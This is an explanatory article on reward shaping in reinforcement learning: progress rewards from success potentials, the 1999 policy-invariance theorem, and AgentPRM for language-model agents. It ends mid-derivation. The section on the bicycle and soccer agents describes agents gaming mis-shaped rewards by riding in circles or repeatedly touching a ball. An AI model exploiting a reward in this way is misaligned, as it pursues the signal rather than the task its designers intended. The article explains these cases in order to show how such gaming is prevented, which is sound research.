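# Progress rewards built from changes in estimated success

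## What a progress reward is and why its steps add up

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by attempting it and receiving numerical rewards. A progress reward is a reward for a single step of an attempt, based on how much closer to success the step seems to have brought the program. In the simplest form, a model estimates the chance of success before and after the step, and the reward is the change in the estimate. A step that raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 gets a reward of 0.4, and a step that lowers it by 0.1 gets a reward of -0.1. Designers of robots and software agents use such rewards because many tasks otherwise provide only one clear signal, which is whether the attempt succeeded or failed at the end.

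### The basic terms

Researchers train real and simulated robot arms to push a peg into a tight hole. In this example, the learning program is the agent. The state is the whole situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the peg and hole and the friction between them. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains an arm in simulation for holes with as little as 0.02 mm of clearance. Its agent receives the fingertip's velocity, the force on it and its position relative to the hole, but not the friction.

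An action is what the agent does at one step, here a small shift or turn of the gripper. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes, and training changes that rule. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. In the real-arm experiments of *SymmGrid* (2026), an episode ends when the peg is in or after 100 steps.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many methods make later rewards count less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum.

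An outcome reward comes only at the end of an episode and is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ma and colleagues count an episode as a success if the peg has reached the required depth and meets the alignment criteria. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, describes this kind of reward as one bit per episode.

### Why learning from the outcome alone is slow

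Early in training, the agent may have no reward to learn from. Suppose an untrained policy inserts the peg once in 200 attempts of 100 steps each. The agent then takes about 20,000 actions to earn its first reward, and the 199 failures all score 0, whether the peg stopped a millimetre short or ended up on the floor. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal given only at the end doesn't show whether the robot is advancing the task, standing still or undoing its progress.

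When an attempt succeeds, a hundred actions may share a single reward of 1, and the learning method must estimate which of them mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) reports that spreading the final reward over every step reinforces useless actions that occurred in a success and suppresses useful ones that occurred in a failure. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of language models trained by reinforcement learning, Zhang (2026) gives the example of a long task with one wrong tool call on the third turn, where dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

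Outcome rewards can still work well when the agent has something to start from, such as demonstrations. The arm in *SymmGrid* started with 20 demonstrations and had only a sparse reward, and it reached a perfect success rate after an average of 18.5 minutes of training. Wan and colleagues cite SimpleVLA-RL, a simulated system that started from one demonstration per task and became nearly perfect with the simulator's success check as its only reward. So progress rewards are mostly useful for speeding up learning and for tasks where early successes are rare. *Event2Reward* (2026) directly compared the two kinds of reward on a real arm learning to insert a plug. The arm took 15 minutes to reach ten successes in a row with progress rewards, and about 45 with outcome rewards alone. Each method was trained only once, so the factor of three is only a rough indication.

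Rewarding intermediate steps also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep learning. In the simulated peg task of *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (2026), the agent collected the rewards for the early stages and then most often stalled just before insertion. The next reward required a precise contact between peg and hole, which the random variation in the agent's actions hardly ever produced.

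### The potential and its differences

A potential Φ is a function that assigns a number to each state. A success potential is meant to estimate the probability that the agent will complete the task from that state. It is a special case of a value function, which Murphy defines as the return an agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy. When the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for success, the expected return equals the probability of success.

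The progress reward for a step is then

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Take an episode of four steps in which the success potential runs through 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0:

| Step | What happens | Φ before | Φ after | Progress reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm brings the peg over the hole | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | The peg catches on the rim and slips sideways | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
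| 3 | The arm realigns the peg, which enters the hole | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | The peg reaches full depth | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 | 0.9 |

The total, 0.9, is the last estimate minus the first, 1.0 − 0.1. This is no accident of the numbers. Each value in the middle enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign as the end of a step and once with a minus sign as the start of the next, so it drops out. For an episode of n steps,

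(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀.

Mathematicians call this cancellation telescoping. Because of it, a path that returns to its starting state earns zero in total, so an agent gains nothing by pulling the peg out and pushing it back in. With a discount factor γ below 1, the plain differences no longer cancel. Multiplying the later potential by γ restores the cancellation, and a 1999 theorem shows that rewards of this form leave the agent's best policies unchanged.

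The rewards telescope even when the estimates are inaccurate, so an error in the middle of an episode puts credit in the wrong place without changing the total. Suppose the model had wrongly put the state after the slip at 0.9 instead of 0.3. The four rewards would have been +0.3, +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3, which still add up to 0.9, but the slip would have received a positive reward and the realignment a negative one.

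An error at the end is more serious, because the last value does not cancel. If a check of the real outcome sets that value, the potential is anchored, meaning that Φ ends at 1 for a success and at 0 for a failure. If Φ starts at 0.1, every successful episode totals 0.9 and every failed one totals −0.1. The gap between them is 1, as with the outcome reward, so in this sense judged progress can stand in for final success. If the last value is the model's own prediction, the gap can shrink to almost nothing. For example, if a peg jams for good in a state where the model's estimate of success is 0.8, the episode still totals 0.7.

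Accurate estimates make the progress reward a fair measure of each action. If the true chance of success under the current policy is 0.4, the chances after the next step must also average 0.4 over everything that policy might do. The expected progress reward is therefore zero for the policy's usual mixture of actions, positive for actions better than that mixture and negative for worse ones. Murphy calls this expected reward the advantage of an action, and much of the work in many training methods goes into estimating it. A progress reward from an exact success potential is a single noisy sample of the advantage, available right after the step.

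### What a "progress" number may measure

A number called progress may be the probability of success, the fraction of the work done, or the share of the allotted time that has passed. All three run from 0 to 1 and rise together when an attempt goes smoothly, so they are easy to confuse.

A jammed peg separates them. Say the peg is nine-tenths of the way in, wedged at a slight angle, at step 60 of 100. By depth, the work is 0.9 done. By the clock, progress is 0.6. The probability of success depends on what the policy will do next: perhaps 0.2 if it only ever pushes harder, and 0.8 if it reliably backs the peg out and tries again. It follows that the correct success potential for one and the same state changes as the agent learns, and a model fitted to an early policy can go stale. Fraction of depth has no such dependence, but it can reward the wrong motion. Ma and colleagues note that with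 very small clearances a slight misalignment presses the peg against the rim, so that moving downward is not necessarily moving in. They therefore multiply the reward for depth by a factor that shrinks with the sideways error, and cut it to zero if a non-round peg is turned too far. (Their reward pays for the position at every step and not for the change in it.)

Elapsed time is an attractive measure of progress because labelling with it takes almost no work. A designer can take a video of a successful demonstration and mark the frame 30 per cent of the way through as 0.3. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the most common automatic way to label progress. It assumes that later means closer to done, which fails when something jams or slips. In the extreme case, a judge that only counted steps up to the limit would give a reward of 0.01 for each, so an arm that failed for 100 steps would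 receive 1.0 in total, while an arm that succeeded in 60 would receive 0.6.

Real models are better than that, but elapsed time still influences their scores. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, with human-reviewed labels for what the robot had physically achieved at each moment. A common test measures how well a model's scores follow the order of the frames in successful attempts. A clock, included as a control, scored perfectly on this test and beat every model. On attempts where the robot lost progress or never finished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task in most cases.

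The quantity a designer should choose depends on how it will be used. If the arm drops the peg within easy reach, the fraction of work done falls sharply, while the chance of eventual success may barely change. For Liang and colleagues, completion is for deciding whether to accept the work, and the chance of success is for deciding whether to intervene. The sum telescopes for any of these quantities, so the total is always the last value minus the first, but its meaning depends on which quantity the potential measures.

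### Judging one observation or two

The progress judge is the model or program that supplies the estimates. One kind of judge scores a single observation, given a description of the task, and ordinary code then subtracts one score from another. A pairwise judge takes observations from before and after the step and scores the change directly. Some intermediate designs score the present moment from the video up to that point, because a single image can be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves several objects and whose first and second grasps look nearly identical.

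Scores for states are much more common. Zhang and colleagues name a single number per state or clip as the most common output in their survey. Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods by what each one estimates. Of these, 29 estimate how far along the task is, 26 estimate a stage, the time left or the expected return, 12 estimate only success or failure, and 24 combine several kinds of estimate. The remaining 23 make relative judgments, but many of these learn from comparisons and then score one item at a time. Only about eight of the 114 methods need a pair of observations for every query.

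There is still a good argument for comparing pairs of images instead of scoring each one separately. A judge scoring a single photograph of a peg resting at the rim needs a scale that stays consistent across lighting, camera angles and tasks. Judging whether the peg is lower than it was a second ago requires only the difference between two nearly identical pictures, which share most of what makes absolute scoring hard. Zhang and colleagues report that models can usually compare alternatives more reliably than they can assign absolute scores.

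The tests by Liang and colleagues complicate this a little. They queried seven general-purpose vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, in two ways: with two neighbouring frames at a time, and with all the frames of a video in order. When given pairs, every model caught more of the moments when the task went backward, but raised more false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 36 per cent of the setbacks from pairs, and about a third of the setbacks it reported were real. From whole videos it caught 24 per cent, and about three quarters of its reports were real. The whole-video query also supplies more context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of judging a change, but it suggests that greater sensitivity to small differences brings more false alarms.

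Changes alone don't determine the value of Φ. If a judge's reported changes add up to +0.4, Φ may have gone from 0.1 to 0.5 or from 0.6 to 1.0. Adding a constant to Φ leaves every difference unchanged, so even accurate changes can't show whether the peg is in unless the value at the start or end is fixed. VLAC, a pairwise judge for robots, deals with this by returning a separate "done" signal with each change, as Wan and colleagues describe.

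A pairwise judge's small errors also add up over many steps. If it overrates each step by 0.005, the total is too high by 0.5 after 100 steps. When each state has its own score instead, the errors in the intermediate scores cancel, because the same score ends one step and begins the next. A pairwise judge scores each pair separately, so its scores can be inconsistent. For example, it may give +0.3 for pushing the peg in and only −0.2 for pulling it out, in which case an agent can gain 0.1 each time it does both.

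## The bicycle agent that rode in circles, and the 1999 theorem on reward shaping

Progress rewards cancel over a round trip only if the penalty for a step back equals the reward for the same step forward. If a designer rewards gains but does not penalize losses, the agent can end up going in circles. The best-known case is a simulated bicycle from 1998. A theorem published in 1999 identifies the extra rewards that cannot cause this problem in any task.

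### A reward for approaching and no charge for turning away

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At each step the agent chose one of nine actions, each combining a torque on the handlebars with a shift of the rider's centre of mass. The agent had to learn to stay upright and find its way at the same time.

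An agent that can barely balance will rarely reach a distant goal by chance, so an extra reward for heading towards the goal can help. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, while heading the other way cost it nothing. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They noted that their reward function favoured this behaviour.

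Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres back. If the agent loses no points for moving away, it earns 60 points per lap. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the episode, so the agent earns more by circling if it has time for at least 17 laps. If it loses 1 point for every metre it moves away, a lap earns 60 − 60 = 0 points.

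*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the theorem, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Every move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. If each move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, the agent gains 2 points by moving right and loses 1 by moving left, so it gains 1 point each time it goes right and back again. It can repeat this forever and eventually collect more than the goal is worth. Adding a matching penalty of 3 for each move left makes the round trip lose 2 points, as it did without the bonus. The bonus and penalty together are loop-neutral, meaning that they sum to zero over every path that returns to its starting state.

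Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. In one example, a soccer-playing agent received a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible, since each new touch added to its total reward and losing contact carried no penalty.

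### What the theorem states

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. Each one has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward R(s, a, s′) for that transition, and the discount factor γ. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

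Let F(s, a, s′) be a reward that a designer adds to R at every step. For the peg-in-hole robot, R could be the outcome reward and F the progress reward. F is potential-based if there is a function Φ of the state such that, for every transition,

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal with R + F is also optimal with R alone, and vice versa.
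- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and an original reward R for which no policy that is optimal with R + F is optimal with R.

Researchers call the property in the first half policy invariance, and adding an F of this form potential-based reward shaping. The theorem's simplest setting is a task that goes on indefinitely with γ below 1. Klassen explains that if γ = 1, the task needs an end state that the agent is certain to reach under any policy and in which it receives no further reward.

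### Why the ranking of actions does not change

Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards along the path, discounted like all others, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The intermediate values cancel as they do without discounting, because the factor γ gives both copies of each value the same weight. After T steps only two terms are left:

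γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a Φ that never exceeds 1, it is below 0.007 after 500 steps. In the limit, shaping changes the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

Now let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. All the paths that enter into this average start in s, so each of them loses exactly Φ(s), and the value with shaping is

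Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action. Suppose the peg is stuck at the rim, Φ is 0.4, pushing harder has a value of 0.5 and backing out has a value of 0.6. Shaping subtracts 0.4 from both values, leaving 0.1 and 0.2, so backing out is still better by 0.1. Since this holds in every state, the best actions are the same with and without shaping, which proves sufficiency.

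The identity holds for every policy, including bad ones. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum still falls 0.05 short after shaping. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

Klassen works through another proof, which uses the Bellman equation instead of following whole paths. In this equation, the optimal Q(s, a) equals the expected next reward plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task with Q − Φ in place of Q, so Q − Φ gives the optimal values for that task.

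Discounting makes the statement about loops slightly more delicate. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a loop may well earn some shaping reward, and that the theorem only rules out a loop that is profitable relative to the original objective. Take γ = 0.99 and a loop from a state with Φ = 0.4 to one with Φ = 0.7 and back. The step up earns 0.293 and the step down −0.304, which after discounting add up to about −0.008. This is no real penalty, since the agent's later shaping rewards will now add up to −0.392 instead of −0.4, and the total is −0.4 either way. (Plain differences without the factor γ would leave a small profit of 0.003 on the same loop.)

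### Why no other form is safe in every task

The proof of necessity shows how to build, for any F that is not potential-based, a task in which adding F leads the agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose first that F depends on the action, so that two actions, a and b, can both lead from s to s′, but F is 0.2 higher for a. In a task where both actions always lead from s to s′ and the original reward is 0.1 higher for b, the agent should choose b, but with F added it chooses a.

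If F depends only on the two states, the recipe needs one more idea. Let e be the state in which the episode ends, and try to construct a potential out of F by setting Φ(e) = 0 and Φ(s) = −F(s, e) for every other state. This potential reproduces F for all steps into e. If it also reproduces F for all other steps, F was potential-based after all. If it fails for some step from s₁ to s₂, then

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, e) − F(s₁, e)

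is not zero. The first two terms are the shaping reward for going from s₁ to the end by way of s₂, and the last is the shaping reward for going there directly. Build a task in which the agent at s₁ can choose between these two routes, and let the original reward favour the route that F disfavours, by half the size of Δ. Adding F then reverses the agent's choice.

Suppose, for example, that an agent gets a bonus of 3 for every move that ends closer to the goal. With γ = 1, reaching the goal in one move earns a bonus of 3, while stopping halfway and then moving to the goal earns 6. The agent will therefore prefer to stop halfway if the original task deducts less than 3 points for it.

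Other extra rewards are not always harmful. Ng and colleagues state only that any other change to the reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the task. For example, the one-sided bonus would do no damage if the bicycle in Klassen's row of positions could not move left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task.

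Bahrpeyma describes two newer constructions from Forbes and co-workers that go beyond a fixed potential and are meant for bonuses that encourage an agent to explore. Generalized Reward Matching lets a designer add any bonus as long as later deductions cancel all of it by the end of the episode. ADOPS corrects the bonus at every step using the learner's value estimates, so that an action that is worse in the original task never becomes the better choice. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare, ADOPS kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than using no bonus. The ADOPS guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, which the 1999 theorem does not require.

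### What a wrong potential costs

The proof of sufficiency does not require Φ to be accurate. A judge that scores a dropped peg at 0.9 and a nearly inserted one at 0.1 does not change the optimal policy, as long as the agent also receives the original reward. However, a bad potential makes the agent take longer to find that policy.

The effect is easiest to see in Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the entry for (s, a) by a fixed fraction of the error

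r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping reward. The other never receives it, but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

On the first step, the shaped learner adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward r, and its table contributes nothing to the error. The other learner receives only r, but its table contributes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The errors are equal, so both learners change their entries by the same amount. The same argument applies to every later step, so their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most common rules for choosing an action use only the differences between a state's entries. Under such a rule, the two learners behave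 the same way throughout training.

A fixed potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state, which the learner corrects from experience. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing how much this guess can matter when the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial values are too low, the time to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the task has no randomness, that time grows only polynomially, because every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to untried ones.

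When a task is small enough to store its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values and leaving the rewards unchanged. This is harder with a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state. Bahrpeyma warns that the exact equivalence may not carry over to neural networks or to rules that depend on the absolute size of the values.

The best guess for Φ would be the optimal value of each state, which would make every optimal value in the shaped task zero. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) describe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent then receives zero for an optimal action and less than zero for any other (on average, if outcomes are random). It no longer needs to plan ahead, because the immediate reward identifies the best action. With only an undiscounted outcome reward, the optimal value of a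 state is the highest chance of success that any policy can reach from there. This is a good theoretical reason for using a success potential, though an estimate fitted to a weak early policy may be far below that highest chance.

Rough estimates can be simple to construct. Ng and colleagues used a grid on which each move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in a random direction otherwise. As Klassen explains, a move towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 units of progress, so the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 estimates the number of moves left, and the potential Φ is the negative of that number. In another version, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with the number of flags already collected.

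### Potentials that change during training

A success potential should change as the agent gets better, and many designers update the model behind it while training goes on. The 1999 proof assumes a fixed Φ. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to rewards of the form

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Each state counts with the potential it had when the agent entered it. The number that ends one step is then still the number that begins the next, and the sum collapses as before, to −Φ(s₀, t₀).

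They tested this on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and earned 100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for that state between 0 and 50, so the shaping reward contained no information and never settled. A second version drew the potential between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which tends to reward moving away. They ran each version 100 times for 1,000 episodes. The agents learned the 41-step route in all versions, but took longer with random shaping than without it. Researchers had previously assumed that an agent could not settle on a policy before its rewards had settled.

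Wiewiora's equivalence fails for such potentials, since the initial values of a table can't include changes that come later.

Devlin and Kudenko also trained two agents together in a small coordination game. With several learners, the theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best equilibrium less than 10 per cent of the time. Random shaping raised that rate because it changed what they explored, but in another game it could just as well lead them to a worse equilibrium.

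A method that stores past steps and learns from them again later must handle changing potentials carefully. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored reward. Suppose the model rated the two states of a step at 0.4 and 0.5 when the step happened, and the updated model rates them at 0.6 and 0.7. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is 0.1 under either version of the model. But a program that combines the old 0.4 with the new 0.7 gives a reward of 0.3, and the terms no longer cancel along the path. Recomputing both numbers with the current model avoids this. The agent is then solving a series of slightly different problems, each with the right optimal policy, but the theorem doesn't establish how well the agent learns as the problems change.

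Bahrpeyma argues that when Φ depends on the learner's internal values, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end of an episode

Devlin and Kudenko sum over infinitely many steps, so no final potential appears in their result. Most training episodes end after a few hundred steps or less. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, carried out the sum for an episode of N steps:

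return with shaping = return without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), so that term is harmless. But its actions determine where the episode ends, and therefore the value of Φ(s_N). If different endings have different potentials, the agent has a reason to prefer the ending with the higher potential.

In an example from Grześ, an agent in a state with Φ = 0 can move to either of two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses wrongly whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and nearly all discount factors in use are far higher than that.

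Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 solves the problem. The shaping reward on the last step is then −Φ(s_N₋₁), and the total for every episode is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. In undiscounted tasks, Φ(s_N) can be any constant, provided it is the same for all endings. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step does not work, because the sum then stops one step earlier and still contains a term that depends on the agent's actions, γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁).

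The rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts short. If training stops the peg episode after 100 steps in a state with Φ = 0.8, the potential at that point has to count as zero, although the same state keeps its 0.8 when the episode continues past it. The agent's last action then receives the whole drop of 0.8, whatever that action was, if the estimate of success doesn't depend on the time remaining. If it does, the drop is spread over the steps in which time was running out.

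With γ = 1, a terminal potential of zero plus a separate outcome reward gives the same reward as an anchored success potential, which ends at 1 after a success, with no outcome reward. In the four-step peg insertion, the success potential runs through 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 before the peg reaches full depth. Under both schemes, the last step earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the episode totals 0.9. The 1 is the outcome reward in the first scheme and the final potential in the second. A failure totals −0.1 under both. A designer who adds an outcome reward and also lets Φ end at 1 counts every success twice, which can make success outweigh other rewards in the task, such as a penalty for time or force.

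Using a model's own prediction as the last value breaks the zero-potential rule, so the theorem no longer applies. Some designers accept this to give credit for unfinished work.

### Scale, offset and learning speed

The theorem identifies rewards that are safe to add, but it doesn't guarantee that they help. Bahrpeyma lists only partial results on whether they do. In one of them, from 2003, Laud and DeJong measure how many decisions lie between an action and the next informative reward. If that number is small, the learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task.

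Two potentials that rank all states identically can lead to very different learning speeds. Adding a constant c to Φ while keeping the terminal potential at zero doesn't change the optimal policy, but with γ below 1 it changes the reward on every step before the last by γc − c. At γ = 0.95, a constant of −20 adds 1 point to each of those steps and 20 points to the last one. The discounted sum of these additions is 20 for every episode, regardless of length, so they favour no policy over another.

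Müller and Kudenko showed why this matters to a learner whose table starts with the same number, Q₀, in every entry. When the agent tries an action for the first time, the entry goes up if the reward, including shaping, is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Otherwise it goes down or stays the same. The agent tends to repeat actions whose entries went up, so for fast learning, the reward should be above that threshold for steps towards the goal and below it for all others. If the task gives a reward of −1 per step and the table starts at zero, the reward may be below the threshold even for good steps, and adding a constant to Φ can correct for that.

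In the grid-world test, Φ measured the distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. The test used γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at the goal and initial values of −1, 0 and 1. For each initial value, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant in Φ matched that value.

The correction can itself cause problems at the end of an episode. In a version of the grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a table of zeros, the matching constant is −20. Because the terminal potential must be zero, ending the episode anywhere then gives a shaping reward of roughly 20, even if the time limit ended it. Some runs learned the route very quickly, while others kept returning to a spot where the time limit had once ended an episode.

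Results with neural networks were less sensitive to the constant offset, though it still mattered. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley, and the agent loses 1 point per step. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the offsets they tried, and it did better with the one that cancelled the penalty per step. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright, offsets that raised the reward per step kept performance close to zero. With no offset or one that lowered the reward, the agent learned faster than without shaping.

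Their analysis also limits the scale of Φ. Reaching the goal should look attractive from the start, and ending anywhere else should not. If the goal reward is 1, there are no other rewards and the agent's value table starts at zero, this requires Φ to lie between 0 and 1 in every state, as a probability does. If a success potential were multiplied by ten to make the progress rewards more noticeable, a state just before the goal might have a potential of 7, and the final step would earn 1 − 7 = −6. The optimal policy would stay the same, but a new agent would learn from its first success to avoid the goal.

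Small steps forward can earn negative rewards, but only when γ is below 1. When Φ is positive, the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive only if the potential rises by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the estimate from 0.700 to 0.705 earns about −0.002. The threshold grows with Φ, so steady progress in small steps can earn positive rewards early in an episode and negative ones near the goal. Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially, which, with the right offset, makes the threshold the same everywhere.

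## Language-model agents rewarded by changes in predicted success

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and uses a tool, for example to search the web or click a button on a page, and the tool's response is added to the transcript. The state is the whole transcript so far. Unlike in the bicycle example, there is no obvious distance to a goal, so designers often use a model's estimate of the chance of success as the potential.

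### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score each action of a language-model agent. They point out that a click on a web page, unlike a step in a mathematical argument, usually isn't right or wrong, since the agent can press the back button. They therefore score each action by two quantities other than correctness.

The promise of an action is Q(s, a), the probability that the agent will complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Progress is the advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the probability of success before the agent has chosen an action. If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, the promise of an action equals the value V of the state it leads to. Progress is then the change in promise from one action to the next:

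Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

This is the progress reward from a success potential.

To show why progress matters, Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page with the comment box. This is an argument against measuring distance to the target page, but an accurate probability of success would not fall at the login page if the policy usually goes on to log in and return.

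The training objective has one term for the squared error in predicted promise and another for the squared error in progress, the change in promise between neighbouring actions. The second term would be redundant if predictions were exact, but the two terms penalize different errors when they aren't. A model that rates every step of an attempt 0.1 too high has no error in progress. A model that is 0.05 too high on one step and 0.05 too low on the next has smaller errors in promise, but its estimate of progress is off by 0.1.

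The model also needs target values to learn from. Monte Carlo estimation, a common method, restarts the agent from every step of an attempt and records the outcomes. In the version that Xi and colleagues used for comparison, the agent restarts 16 times from each step, and the step's target value is 1 if any attempt succeeds. This takes a lot of computation, and the result isn't quite a probability of success. If the agent succeeds from some state 10 per cent of the time, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 81 per cent of the time.

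AgentPRM learns from complete attempts without restarting any of them. The target for the last action is the real outcome. The target for an earlier action is the model's current prediction, corrected by the changes in its predictions over the rest of the attempt, with later changes counting for less. Over repeated updates, information about real outcomes spreads back to the earlier steps. Monte Carlo estimation required the agent to generate 1.9 times as much text as this method in a simulated web shop and 2.8 times as much in a grid world.

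### What the AgentPRM experiments found

Most of the experiments used the scores to choose between actions, without training the agent further. In the largest search, the agent kept eight unfinished attempts at a time, generated eight possible next actions for each, and continued with the eight that scored highest. Xi and colleagues compared AgentPRM with a model trained to judge whole attempts and with one that learned step values by labelling every step with the result of its attempt. The results below are for an agent with 3 billion parameters and show success rates in per cent, except for BabyAI, which reports an average reward.

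| Scoring model | WebShop (buying a product) | BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | TextCraft (crafting items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step values | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test had only about 100 tasks, so the lead of 0.7 points in BabyAI means little, but the lead of about 20 points in WebShop is too large to be chance. AgentPRM also gained more from a larger search. In WebShop, its success rate rose from 61.0 to 76.0 per cent as the search grew from two attempts with two actions each to eight with eight. The success rate with the model of step values rose from 50.5 to 59.0 per cent and then fell to 54.5. A larger search gives more chances to find an action that the scoring model overrates. When the agent made several complete attempts and submitted the one with the highest final score, AgentPRM needed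 about an eighth as many attempts as the other models for the same average performance.

The two step-scoring models differ in both their target values and the progress term, so the table can't show how much the progress term contributed. Xi and colleagues also trained AgentPRM without the progress term, and performance on the agent tasks fell with every way of choosing actions. In a smaller experiment, they used the scores as rewards to train agents in BabyAI and TextCraft with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns its own estimate of state values alongside the policy. Training was steadier and reached higher scores with AgentPRM than with the other scoring models.

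### If the potential is the true chance of success

Let V(s) be the exact probability that the current policy π completes the task from state s, and let Φ = V, without discounting. Two averages connect V and Q:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

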